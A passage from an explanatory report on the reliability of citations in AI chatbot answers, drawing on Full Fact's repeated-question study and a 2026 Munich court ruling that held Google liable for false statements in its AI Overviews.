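In HALLUHARD, the two students needed around ten hours to check the citations in ten answers properly, because they had to understand the papers before they could decide whether a claim was accurate. Few people would spend an hour checking one chatbot reply when they could use that time to read the papers themselves.

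The Decoder reports that studies have found people almost never click on the sources in AI Overviews. Shah and Bender worried about this before chatbots with search were common.

Search mostly removes the errors that are quick to find, such as citations of papers that don't exist. In the SimpleQA example, the paper is real, and a user has to find the relevant sentence in it to discover that it requires answers that don't change over time.

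Even a careful reader of the source will miss some errors. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In the first phase, its staff graded by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Besides accuracy, the staff looked at whether the chatbots cited good sources, gave current information, stayed consistent and treated civic questions fairly.

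Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or didn't reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The chatbots were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.

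A link doesn't protect a user from either of the first two problems. An answer can faithfully repeat a government page that was correct last year, or one that applies only in England. Someone in Scotland who opened the page would find the same rule there and might conclude that the chatbot was right. They would notice the mistake only if they already knew that the rule varies or has changed.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make such errors, and the selection favored subjects on which misinformation matters. The daily repetition is more useful because, as the report's title suggests, a chatbot can get a question wrong one day and right the next. A user who checks one answer carefully therefore learns little about the answer someone else will get.

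### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In 2026 a German court considered whether the chance to check the sources excuses a false answer. Google's AI Overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams, subscription traps and other dubious practices. According to The Decoder, the Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that none of the linked sources made the connection. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* adds that the top search result, a law firm's article with a title beginning "Beware of", didn't mention the publishers.

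This is the same failure as citing a real court case for a point it doesn't support, but here the unsupported claims were about real businesses. The court issued a temporary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) barring Google from repeating most of the statements. Google faces fines of up to $285,000 for violating it, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

German law had previously given search engines a good deal of protection. A platform that merely passes on other people's information is liable only if someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The Munich court decided that this rule didn't apply because an overview evaluates the search results and presents a new statement, which the court treated as Google's own.

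Google argued that users could check the summary by following the links, and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments. It compared an overview to a newspaper teaser. A publisher is liable for a teaser that readers can understand on its own, even when the full article would correct the impression it gives. The court also observed that overviews would be much less useful if everyone considered them unreliable.

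The court also had a practical reason. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites hadn't made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, effectively nobody would be responsible for a statement that first appeared in the summary.

The court held that only Google could check the overviews, at least by comparing them with the pages they were based on. Research on faithfulness uses judge models for this kind of comparison, and Google already uses them to grade responses in its FACTS tests. Such a check might well have caught a claim about a company that the source never named. It would be less reliable for subtler errors, as HALLUHARD's judge shows, and it wouldn't catch false claims that an overview accurately repeated from a page. In the Munich case, the false claims weren't in the sources.

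Google told The Decoder in June that the Munich court's ruling wasn't final and that the overwhelming majority of its overviews were accurate. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that month that the company was set to appeal.
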